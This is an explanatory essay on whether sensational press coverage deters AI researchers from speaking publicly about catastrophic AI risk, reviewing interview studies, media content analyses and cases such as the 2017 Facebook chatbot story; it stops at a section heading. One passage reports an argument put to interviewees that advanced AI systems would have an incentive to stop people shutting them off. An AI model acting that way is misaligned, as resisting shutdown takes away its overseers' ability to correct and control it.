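# Does sensational media coverage deter researchers from speaking publicly about AI risk?

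## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous the technology could become. Some think it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that would kill a large part of humanity or do lasting damage to civilisation. Some go further and speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most people learn what scientists think through the mass media, and reporters covering this subject have often drawn on science fiction. This has led some people in the field to complain that scientists with serious concerns keep them private because they expect the press to turn a careful remark into a story about killer robots.

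If sensational coverage deters researchers from speaking publicly about AI risk, voters and legislators hear from an unrepresentative part of the profession, and fixing this depends partly on newsrooms. Otherwise, researchers are either quiet for other reasons or less quiet than people suppose. No known study directly measures how much press coverage deters AI researchers from speaking, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

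### Where the claim comes from

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of the reasons people give for dismissing the dangers of AI, calls this idea "Terminator-aversion". It describes it as "likely" that, because the media sensationalise the subject, many AI researchers equate any mention of AI risk, consciously or not, with "pseudoscientific ideas from Hollywood blockbusters". The two-sentence entry cites no survey, interview or case.

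Terminator-aversion is also more about belief than speech. A researcher who has it dismisses AI risk and so has no concerns to withhold, whereas the complaint about killer-robot stories is that they silence researchers who are worried. A journalist seeking comment would find it hard to tell the two kinds of researcher apart, which is one reason people confuse them. Yampolskiy has a separate entry, "Keep it Quiet", for the view that researchers should avoid discussing AI risk in public, but the motives he gives are fear for research funding and fear of regulation.

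A year earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020) had come closer to the claim in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They asked why technical research agendas contained so little about existential risk, and offered four possible reasons. The problem has too many stakeholders for one researcher to take on. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant work is easier to explain through smaller, concrete safety problems. Finally, the idea first became popular as science fiction, and recent media reports had drawn heavily on that fiction, which they called "a deterrent for some academics". They gave no data for this either, and they were explaining a shortage of technical papers, not of interviews. Both statements also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they refer to media coverage from the 2010s.

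### Four links in a chain

Sensational coverage is reporting that makes a claim more dramatic or more certain than its source did, through headlines, images, omissions or framing. Misreporting is a narrower term for attributing to a speaker something they did not say or mean, which includes quoting them accurately but out of context. Deterrence means that a researcher says less in public than they otherwise would because of the coverage they expect.

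The claim then joins four assertions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Journalists distort what researchers tell them about AI risk.
2. Researchers expect this and say less in public as a result.
3. The researchers who say less hold different opinions from those who carry on.
4. Policymakers therefore hear a skewed sample of expert opinion.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails.

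Researchers may keep talking to the press even after it distorts their work. Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020), in *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, interviewed 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing technology. All 12 described at least one case in which they thought the media had miscommunicated their work. One had told a reporter that the US Department of Defense had not funded a project, and the reporter named the department as a funder anyway. Yet the participants still dealt with the press and had found ways to do it better. The sample is biased towards that result, because researchers who had stopped talking to the press after a bad story were unlikely to be in it. One participant preferred to publicise only findings that were fully formed or not sensitive, and a forecast of catastrophe from AI is neither.

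*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) cites earlier work in which some AI researchers and developers complained that their findings lose nuance outside the laboratory and that media coverage lacks scientific precision. These complaints support the claims that coverage distorts AI research and that researchers expect it to, but they don't show whether the people complaining then spoke publicly less.

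Deterrence need not change the balance of opinion the public hears. If misreporting drove off worried and unworried researchers at the same rate, the public would hear from fewer researchers, but in the same proportions. Worried researchers may be deterred more, because their remarks are easier to inflate, but sceptics also have reasons to stay away. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction". If people like him stop answering, the remaining respondents will sound more alarmed than the profession is, the reverse of what the complaint predicts.

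Finally, a sample can be skewed even if no one is deterred. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people one observes, such as those who agree to speak, differ from those one does not. Journalists create one when they keep calling the same few professors. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 30 years of coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both the United States and the United Kingdom. When coverage is that concentrated, other researchers' fears about speaking have little effect on what newspaper readers learn. Policymakers do not rely on newspapers alone, since they can hold hearings, commission briefings or meet scientists informally.

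### What researchers can do instead of keeping quiet

Silence is only one way researchers can respond when they expect to be misreported, and it comes in degrees. *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, an interview study of researchers in Sweden who had met with hostility, found that expecting a backlash delayed publication but did not prevent it.

A researcher can also soften a concern by stating it in public more weakly than they hold it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, gives what he takes to be an example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger,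 and included superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map". Soares is an advocate telling a story that suits his case, and only he vouches for what the guests privately believed. He also blames their mildness on shame and political tactics, and his story involves no reporter.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, documents something similar in published papers. He argues that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, often play down their field's successes in response to hype. For example, a 2017 paper showed that a simple algorithm could fool reading-comprehension software. Later papers kept citing that result as evidence about current systems, although the best systems it tested made more than twice as many errors as the best of 2021. This is the closest thing in AI to a written record of researchers softening their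 claims, but it concerns what the systems can do, while the complaint concerns catastrophe. Many of these researchers may also have believed what they wrote, in which case they softened nothing.

Other researchers change where they speak. One of the people whom Smith and colleagues interviewed wrote a blog to keep control of the framing, although academics online reach largely other academics. Another refused live radio and television, where no one can edit afterwards. A group can also control its setting by keeping journalists out. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015, it admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) gives the reason as "candid and constructive discussions" and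 does not mention misquotation. Most of the speakers later posted their talks, so a closed meeting can keep less from the public than it first seems to.

Some people respond to sensational coverage by speaking more. Smith and colleagues advise researchers swamped by requests that a well-handled interview can correct a story already in circulation. They describe one team that argued for most of a day about whether to answer a newspaper it despised. By the time the team agreed to answer, the paper had run the story without its comment. One of the Swedish interviewees saw denial of the science as a good sign, because it meant the work was relevant.

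### Why the claim is hard to test

Researchers who stop speaking publicly are difficult to find. *From visibility to vulnerability* (2026), a survey of scientists who had been attacked after communicating their work, found that 55% of the women and 43% of the men had told no one what happened. A researcher who ignores a journalist's call has even less to report. Counting the scientists who were attacked would not show how many were deterred, either, because almost one in four respondents said the attacks did not affect them. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) count self-censorship as a form of scientific censorship, and say that scholars rarely study censorship empirically because it is difficult to detect.

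The public record alone can't show that researchers are being deterred, because we also need to know what they think in private. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, partly to check whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" matched the profession's views. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, according to the team's account in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. That figure leaves out anyone who ranks extinction second, so it doesn't measure how many researchers are concerned about it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every quiet researcher is afraid to speak, since many may be more concerned about other things.

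People's stated fears are also a poor guide to what they do. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a set of National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants, mostly on sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew no money. Two to three years later, Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists involved. Of the 82 who replied, 71% agreed that the affair had created a chilling effect and 54% reported feeling nervous, fearful or paranoid. Yet all but eight had sent the NIH another proposal.

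The researchers' fear had changed their proposals, but a count of proposals would not have shown it. Of the respondents, 51% had removed words likely to attract attention. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. Another 24% went beyond wording, with 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them and 7% reframing them. About a tenth said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise their work, but they censored themselves too. A count of how often AI researchers appear in the press could mislead in the same way, because it would detect researchers who stopped speaking but not those who softened what they said.

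Fear of sensational coverage is also hard to separate from other reasons for silence. A scientist at an AI company may worry about a sensational headline, colleagues' scorn and the employer's rules on outside comment all at once. If each of these alone would keep the scientist quiet, better journalism by itself would change nothing. The scientist might still name the press when asked, because blaming reporters is safer than blaming an employer.

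### What better evidence would look like

Kempner's study is a useful model because of how she chose her subjects. She started from a list of 162 scientists involved in a known event and approached all of them, whatever they had done since. About half replied, and she interviewed 30 at length. She acknowledges the study's weaknesses. Respondents were recalling events from years before. Three people refused to take part because they feared a court might demand the data, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could be biased in either direction. The design could not establish cause. The event was also a political attack that threatened the scientists' livelihoods, which is more serious than a bad article.

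A study of this claim would start with researchers whom the press has quoted on catastrophic AI risk, and would check each article against a recording or transcript to see whether it misrepresented them. It would follow the misrepresented researchers and similar ones who were quoted fairly, from before the article until well after it. It would record which interviews they accept and decline and how strongly they word their public statements, and use confidential questionnaires to measure how strong their private views are. If bad coverage deters researchers, the gap between their private and public views should widen after they are misrepresented, but not after they are quoted fairly. In 2020, Critch and Krueger called for measures of whether AI researchers feel comfortable expressing their views honestly to each other and to the public, which would provide some of this evidence.

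Some existing studies could provide more evidence than they have so far. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) kept all participants anonymous by default, then gave them 48 hours to revise their answers or put their name to the transcript. Records of who chose to be named, and what they toned down first, would be direct evidence of whether researchers soften their views when speaking publicly.

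Separating the effect of press coverage from the other causes of silence probably requires an experiment. An experimenter could ask a random sample of AI scientists the same question about catastrophic risk and vary only the terms. The first group would expect a newspaper to quote them by name. The second would also expect to be named, but could check the quotation and the headline before publication. The third would stay anonymous. The right to check removes most of the danger of misreporting but doesn't change how colleagues and employers might react. If the second group answered as guardedly as the first, and only the anonymous group spoke more freely, that would suggest that something other than the press deters scientists from speaking.

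## How does the press cover AI risk, and how have researchers' words been misreported?

People who complain about killer-robot stories assume that journalists regularly distort what researchers tell them about AI risk, and many people who build AI agree. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (May 2024) that computer scientists at technology companies often complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". But he thought the research mostly showed that AI coverage takes its lead from industry and is generally positive, even uncritical.

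Content analysis, in which researchers code a large sample of articles for tone, subject or sources, can show whose description of the overall coverage is more accurate. It can't detect misreporting, because the coders see the article but not the interview behind it. Detecting misreporting requires individual cases in which the AI researcher's own account is available.

### Is the coverage positive or frightening?

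Before the release of ChatGPT, most studies found what Nielsen describes. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which he dates to 2018, covers eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. According to Nielsen, nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. He also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and concluded that most had found positive coverage with an economic slant.

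In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and drawbacks 37%. The most common drawback was that the technology did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" almost never appeared.

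The tone varied with the newspaper. The Wall Street Journal focused mainly on benefits in 58% of its articles, compared with 29% for the Washington Post. The tone varied even more with the sources quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

Coverage became more fearful after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* compares the six months before and after that date, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The share of articles containing language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In a sample of 400 sentences with such language, two annotators judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those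 from after it. Much of the increase concerned specific problems such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to around 30% of the sampled sentences, and these are closer to the kind of coverage researchers complain about.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) analyzes 1,682 headlines from the same twelve months in ten European and American newspapers. Negative sentiment rose by 59% after ChatGPT's release, and positive sentiment fell by 26%. The study's "AI anxiety" index, which combines features such as clickbait and wording that presents AI as an independent agent, rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. The index is less trustworthy than the sentiment figures because its components are not very consistent with one another (a reliability score of 0.587, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Only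 273 of the headlines date from before ChatGPT, so the baseline is also small.

Coverage can be mostly positive and still have become more frightening. Most of the studies that describe it as positive cover the years before ChatGPT, and later studies measure the change from that starting point. Even after the change, more than half of the articles on the 18 news sites contained no language of danger. In a master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 American articles and found that their emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while their language about the future became more optimistic.

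The amount of coverage probably explains a good part of the disagreement. The 18 sites went from an average of 132 articles about AI a month to 842. Articles containing language of danger went from about 50 a month to almost 380, so someone who followed the news would have seen more than seven times as many, although their share of AI coverage had grown by only seven percentage points. The attention did not fade quickly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, with further surges in May 2023 and early 2024.

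Very little of this coverage is about existential risk. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported some harm from AI. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of that group, or about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of the whole collection. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harm. These figures are rough because a language model did the sorting and put about 15% of the test items in a plainly wrong category. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

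The tone of AI coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American articles in their comparison group, which appeared in the search but were not mainly about AI, were also negative. An American scientist who finds AI coverage gloomy may therefore be noticing the tone of American news in general.

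North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to include a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or greed. Adjusting for their more negative sentiment cut this gap to 5 points. That may overcorrect, since ending with a warning usually makes a story read as negative.

Almost all of these samples end in 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the current balance of coverage. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) is more recent, and its coders rated 47% of 498 articles positive. But it covers only the use of AI in Danish companies, a topic likely to attract positive stories.

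The average tone of AI news also doesn't show what matters to a researcher worried about catastrophe, which is how accurately reporters treat people who raise that subject. None of these studies isolates it. An article that accurately reports a scientist's fear of extinction counts as negative, and a cheerful article can misrepresent its source badly.

### Four cases of distortion

The best-known case began with bargaining experiments that Facebook's AI researchers described in June 2017. Two chatbots had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each bot valued the items differently and did not know the other's values. In some experiments the researchers rewarded the bots for a good deal but not for good English, and over thousands of conversations the bots' messages drifted into repetitive shorthand. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the rewards to keep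 the bots using English.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), written by the Indian fact-checkers Boom, traces how reports about Facebook's bots became a horror story. On 14 July, the design site Co.Design quoted two of the researchers, Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra, and correctly reported that Facebook had chosen to make the bots use plain English. But in its headline, Co.Design asked whether we should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. The next day, Elon Musk called AI an existential risk in a speech to American governors, and he and Mark Zuckerberg soon argued about it publicly.

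At the end of July a site called Inquisitr tied the strangest lines of dialogue from Facebook's chatbots to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. By then the story was that Facebook had shut its AI down because it was out of control. Britain's Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

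Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Business Standard printed Batra's rebuttal but then repeated the claim that the bots had created a language only AI could understand. Batra had already explained the shorthand to Co.Design, saying that repeating a word five times could mean wanting five of an item.

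Most of the fault here lies with reporters who copied one another, but the researchers' phrasing contributed slightly. Batra had told Co.Design that such programs "invent codewords for themselves". Lewis later answered Snopes at length. Batra did not reply to Boom's questions, but this does not necessarily mean that the press had silenced him.

Geoffrey Hinton's dispute with the New York Times was much milder. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had left Google, and Cade Metz reported his departure in the newspaper on 1 May 2023. Hinton objected the same day in a tweet, which Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google", but that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He thought Google had behaved responsibly.

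Some of the press did report this correction. The next day, DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included it near the top. Other outlets took a more personal angle. Prakash (2023) put Hinton's regret over his life's work in the headline of *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*.

Hinton objected to what the Times article implied, not to a false quotation, so at most the article left out context. He was also defending his former employer. He did not say that the Times had exaggerated his fears about AI, and he kept talking about them. His tweet correcting the record did give critics something to use against him. The HeraldNet opinion column *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner* treated the tweet as revealing and argued that his concerns would have been more effective if he had raised them several years earlier.

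Distortion can also make AI look better than the evidence supports. In September 2019 CNN reported on a study under a headline suggesting that AI may diagnose disease as well as medical specialists do. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist by AI researchers, criticizes this article. The study had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted by CNN stressed that this was the study's real message. CNN put the quotation at the end and illustrated the article with a robot arm shaking a human hand. The critics fault CNN for burying the point, not for misquoting the expert, so this too was a loss of context.

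Even critics of the press can stretch a quotation. A 2018 Guardian article, excerpted in *The unhinged discourse around AI*, describes how the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton watched the Facebook story turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap". Six years later, Nielsen cited the article but wrote that Lipton had applied that last phrase to media coverage of AI in general. This did little harm, because Lipton also spoke of an "AI misinformation epidemic" and plainly had a low opinion of the coverage. He had kept talking to journalists, first to The Register in 2017 and then to the Guardian.

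These cases show that misreporting happens, but not how often. They are also an imperfect fit for the complaint, because none involves a journalist exaggerating a researcher's measured warning about catastrophe. The Facebook researchers had given no warning at all, and the press introduced the idea of catastrophe itself. If anything, that should worry researchers on ordinary projects, including those who think talk of extinction is nonsense.

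### Who gets the blame

Researchers' advice to journalists has focused more on overselling AI than on misquotation. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* draws on more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Some of the pitfalls would apply to a killer-robot story, such as using pictures of humanoid robots or describing software as if it had a will of its own. Most concern overselling, such as repeating phrases from press releases, accepting claims about future progress without evidence, and leaving a tool's limitations to the last paragraphs. The pitfall closest to misreporting researchers' words is giving a false account of what a study found. Another is treating a company's own researchers as neutral. The paper set out to collect misleading articles, so its list can't show how common any of these faults are.

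Kurenkov's *AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers* also drew on a survey of researchers, some of them at Stanford's AI laboratory. He harshly criticizes tabloids and clickbait sites, comparing their portrayals to science fiction, but praises specialist reporters for consistently accurate work. He names two, including Cade Metz, whom Hinton later corrected. Speaking only to well-regarded specialists therefore reduces a researcher's risk of a bad story but can't eliminate it.

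Some journalists accept much of this criticism. The readers' editor of The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, admitted that its Metroplus section had run the Facebook story on 1 August 2017, partly because it followed the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. The main section's editors had rejected the same story after basic checks. They asked for the primary source and the experts behind it, and saw that the agency was only repeating another outlet's report. More accurate accounts appeared within 12 hours.

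Reporters often lack time for such checks. Svea Eckert, a German technology journalist, has been interviewing colleagues about why AI coverage falls short. In ESMH's *Covering AI*, a 2026 interview, she describes a conflict between the speed of the news and the time it takes to understand the technology. She says many newsrooms are struggling or improvising. She agrees that coverage swings between enthusiasm and apocalyptic warnings, but adds that both stories often come from the companies.

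Lipton had made a similar point about the Facebook affair, telling The Register that large corporate laboratories were partly responsible because they promoted their breakthroughs so aggressively.

Other critics think reporters print sources' predictions of disaster without enough scrutiny. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s. He argues that the cigarette makers responded to unwelcome evidence by sowing doubt, whereas AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. Nielsen cites similar work by the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says stories about extinction divert attention from present harms such as discrimination.

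Allaham and colleagues found that extinction was a minor theme up to October 2024, even among articles about harm, which fits poorly with the idea of a flood of such stories. A few prominent stories may still have had a large effect, which a count of articles would miss because it gives a front-page comparison with the atom bomb the same weight as a short item about a new app. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in all three countries.

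This criticism describes a different fault from misreporting, since a newspaper can print a scientist's alarming claim exactly as the scientist made it. Journalists who accept the criticism will question such claims harder and ask who profits from them. That should improve their articles, but it won't necessarily make a worried researcher more willing to talk to the press.

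## What do AI researchers say about dealing with the press?

Early in 2024 David Reid, a professor of artificial intelligence at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC that he would give media reporting on AI about two out of ten, as Nielsen records. He wanted more nuance and complained that the media talk about AI as if it were a single thing. His low opinion of the coverage did not keep him from talking to the press. Others who share it may have stopped speaking publicly, but someone would have to ask them in private to find out.

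Since 2017, academics have conducted well over 200 long interviews with AI researchers about hype, funding, regulation and the future of the technology. None of these projects set out to learn whether bad coverage had led researchers to say less, so the evidence on deterrence consists of passing remarks and of what interviewees did not mention when they had the chance.

### Frustration with killer robots

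In the largest project, John Gallagher, who teaches English at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about the hype around their field, the difficulty of explaining technical knowledge, and the pressure to publish (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025, *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*). Most held doctorates and worked in higher education, according to the University of Notre Dame, whose technology ethics laboratory funded the work. The researchers often had to deal with misconceptions that came from hype. According to Notre Dame's summary, news coverage often amplified both inflated expectations and unrealistic fears, and much public misunderstanding came from a "Hollywood effect" created by films such as *The Terminator*.

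These researchers thought that coverage misleads people in both directions. The summary lists four communication problems: misleading coverage, the rush to publish, the difficulty of explaining technical work to outsiders, and confusion between AI and machine learning. Reluctance to speak publicly is not on the list. Researchers who keep running into misconceptions are presumably still talking to the people who hold them. Some of the interviewees also made videos or posted on social media, which lets them reach the public without a reporter, whatever their reasons.

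In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, almost all chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so it did not attract only people who were already worried. During the interviews, Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

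In a talk on the first 86 interviews, Gates (2022) said it was "very common" for researchers to express frustration with public perception of AI. They heard a lot of talk about *Terminator* and other rhetoric based on fear. This frustration came up in discussions of whether AI would ever match human abilities, and some researchers used the film to explain what they did not expect to happen. Their reaction is closer to Yampolskiy's "Terminator-aversion" than to deterrence, because they were impatient with the idea of an AI catastrophe, and Gates does not describe anyone who believed in it but was afraid to say so.

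Many of the researchers Gates interviewed had no developed opinion to hide. Only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and most had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years. Ignorance or lack of interest probably explains more of their silence than the press does, since they published at the field's main conferences and most had still never come across the central term in the debate. A researcher can, however, worry about catastrophe without knowing the word "alignment". The interviews took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and far more of the researchers would know the term today.

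They were also fairly willing to share their views. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 83 of the 97 (86%) agreed to let Gates share anonymised transcripts of conversations in which many responded to arguments about human extinction for the first time. It would be useful to know how many would have agreed to be named, or to let a newspaper print extracts. Gates also had a question about what the public and the media worry about, but none about whether the researchers themselves avoided reporters.

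In the third project, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) noticed that few AI specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped public opinion and government policy. Well-known people with no technical background in AI had dominated those debates. This is what we would expect if the press had frightened the specialists away. Galanos then interviewed 25 specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019, mainly about promises and funding. They said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating a little to win funding.

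One veteran specialist, whom Galanos calls Aaron Auticous, defended the bold forecasts of AI's founders as "motivational statements". He said they were meant to make people want to join in, and that qualifying them would have spoiled the effect. But he worried that politicians now mistook such statements for predictions. Another specialist, who works on autonomous vehicles and is strongly interested in public outreach, wished that his colleagues would make fewer "wild promises". Researchers who make such claims to funders have reason to fear being quoted accurately as well as being misquoted.

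The thesis also offers a little evidence that some specialists will speak under their own names. Galanos used pseudonyms throughout, but apologises in the acknowledgements to interviewees who had been happy to be named or had insisted on it. A doctoral thesis is a much safer place to be quoted than a tabloid, but at least some specialists were willing to criticise their own field's promises in public when, by their account, hype was harming it.

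### Researchers who had been misquoted

The most direct testimony is second-hand. In *Should we believe the hype?*, Gorey (2019) quotes Scott Brennen, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* and had been talking to AI scientists about their dealings with the media. Brennen said many of them felt a growing expectation to do public outreach and wanted to do it, but other factors discouraged them. For example, some were "very concerned that, in the past, they were misquoted".

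Of everything reported from interviews with AI researchers, Brennen's statement best fits the second link of the claim, because it connects past misreporting to reluctance about outreach. But it is one sentence in a news article, and he did not say how many researchers felt this way, whether the misquotations concerned catastrophe, or whether anyone had turned down an interview as a result. He also described two opposing influences on these researchers without saying which was stronger.

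Gorey adds that Barry O'Sullivan, a leading Irish AI academic, shared the sentiment. But his example was a new national code of research integrity, which says scientists who comment in public should make clear whether they are giving facts or opinions. That might make a scientist more careful in an interview, but the cause would be the research community's own rule rather than press coverage. O'Sullivan was also relaxed about hype, saying that researchers exaggerate a little and journalists then shift the emphasis, as people do when they tell each other stories.

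Later in 2019, the Reuters Institute published *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, in which Brennen and three colleagues studied silence more systematically. They identified the 150 most cited academic AI experts in the United Kingdom and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often major newspapers and other outlets had mentioned each one in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019. About 62% of the British experts and 56% of the American ones had no mentions.

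The ten scholars whom the press mentioned most received 70% of coverage (77% in Britain). *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* mistakenly attributes the 70% share to the ten most cited scholars, who received only 7.5% of mentions in Britain and 3.6% in America. Scientific standing had no measurable relationship with press attention.

More than half of the leading experts were therefore absent from the news. Brennen and his colleagues acknowledged earlier research showing that some scholars hesitate to speak to the media, but thought the pattern had more to do with how journalists work. Reporters short of time go back to people who have already given them a quick and usable quotation. One British journalist said that once you find somebody who speaks well, you stick with them "for maybe too long". Others admitted to reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles,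 so a researcher who appears once tends to appear again. Reporters may never have contacted many of the missing experts.

Employment was more strongly associated with press mentions than anything else the study measured. Experts with ties to industry received an estimated 35 times as many mentions as other experts in Britain and 21 times as many in America, though these estimates are very uncertain. Companies have large press offices that promote their researchers to reporters, and journalists told the institute that they received a steady stream of pitches about AI. Fame may also lead to industry jobs, because companies like to hire academics who are already well known. Both explanations could hold even if other academics were not afraid to speak publicly.

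Two of the researchers who spoke to the Reuters Institute treated poor coverage as a reason to speak. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she wanted to "myth-bust" by giving people the truth behind the headline. David Hogg of the University of Leeds wanted to give an accurate picture of what AI systems do and where they fall short. Both had agreed to appear by name in a study about the media, so they are hardly typical of researchers who avoid the press. But a survey that asked only whether researchers expected to be misquoted would not distinguish those who speak anyway from those who have stopped speaking publicly.

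### What researchers bring up unprompted

If fear of sensational coverage were a major reason scientists stay silent about catastrophe, it should come up in long interviews about why their colleagues don't engage with the subject. Nathan and Hyams (2022) came close to this in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. They held 15 interviews lasting 30 to 80 minutes, about half with people working on AI and half with people in biotechnology. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their field. The interviews covered their backgrounds, their views on catastrophic risks, how well existing governance dealt with those risks, how to improve it, and who should take the lead.

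Four themes emerged. The first was what Nathan and Hyams call the engineering mindset, a preference for understanding and building things, which leaves little interest in policy. One senior AI researcher said he preferred not to think about such matters because he found them a mixture of "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that people building advanced AI knew somebody would have to create the laws and institutions to control it, but thought of this as "somebody else's job". The second was self-government, or how far scientists regulate their own work. The third was incentives, especially money. For instance, better pay for technical work drew skilled people away from policy. The last was norms and persuasion, which included academic fashion and the distance between AI researchers and the separate community that works on AI safety.

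None of the four explanations researchers gave for their colleagues' disengagement involves the press. The paper mentions newspapers only in its background section, when discussing experiments on a flu virus. This counts against the idea that fear of reporters dominates researchers' thinking about catastrophic risk, since they freely offered plenty of other explanations.

None of the AI researchers Nathan and Hyams interviewed raised the press, but this is fairly weak evidence because there were only seven or eight of them. If one in five AI researchers would raise the press without prompting, a random sample of that size would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of including none of them. This sample was not random, since Nathan and Hyams began with their own contacts, asked them to suggest others and then filled gaps. The topic guide also made the press less likely to come up, because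 people asked how to govern dangerous research will talk about regulators, funders and journals, and may not think to mention an interview they declined. The paper was with the publisher by January 2021, so the interviews took place before AI became front-page news.

The interviewees often said that they cared about these risks but their colleagues did not. Nathan and Hyams see two possible explanations. The colleagues may really be indifferent, and the interviewees may be the minority with something to say. Or scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another. That would be a form of silence, but fear of reporters would not explain it, since it occurs among colleagues.

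One interviewee did have a reason to avoid publicity. This person said that warning the world about a new and highly destructive technology makes people want to explore it, and that more attention makes it easier to work out how to build it. The worry is about information hazards, which are true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A scientist with this worry would consider an accurate, widely read article more dangerous than a silly one.

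### The conference that admitted no reporters

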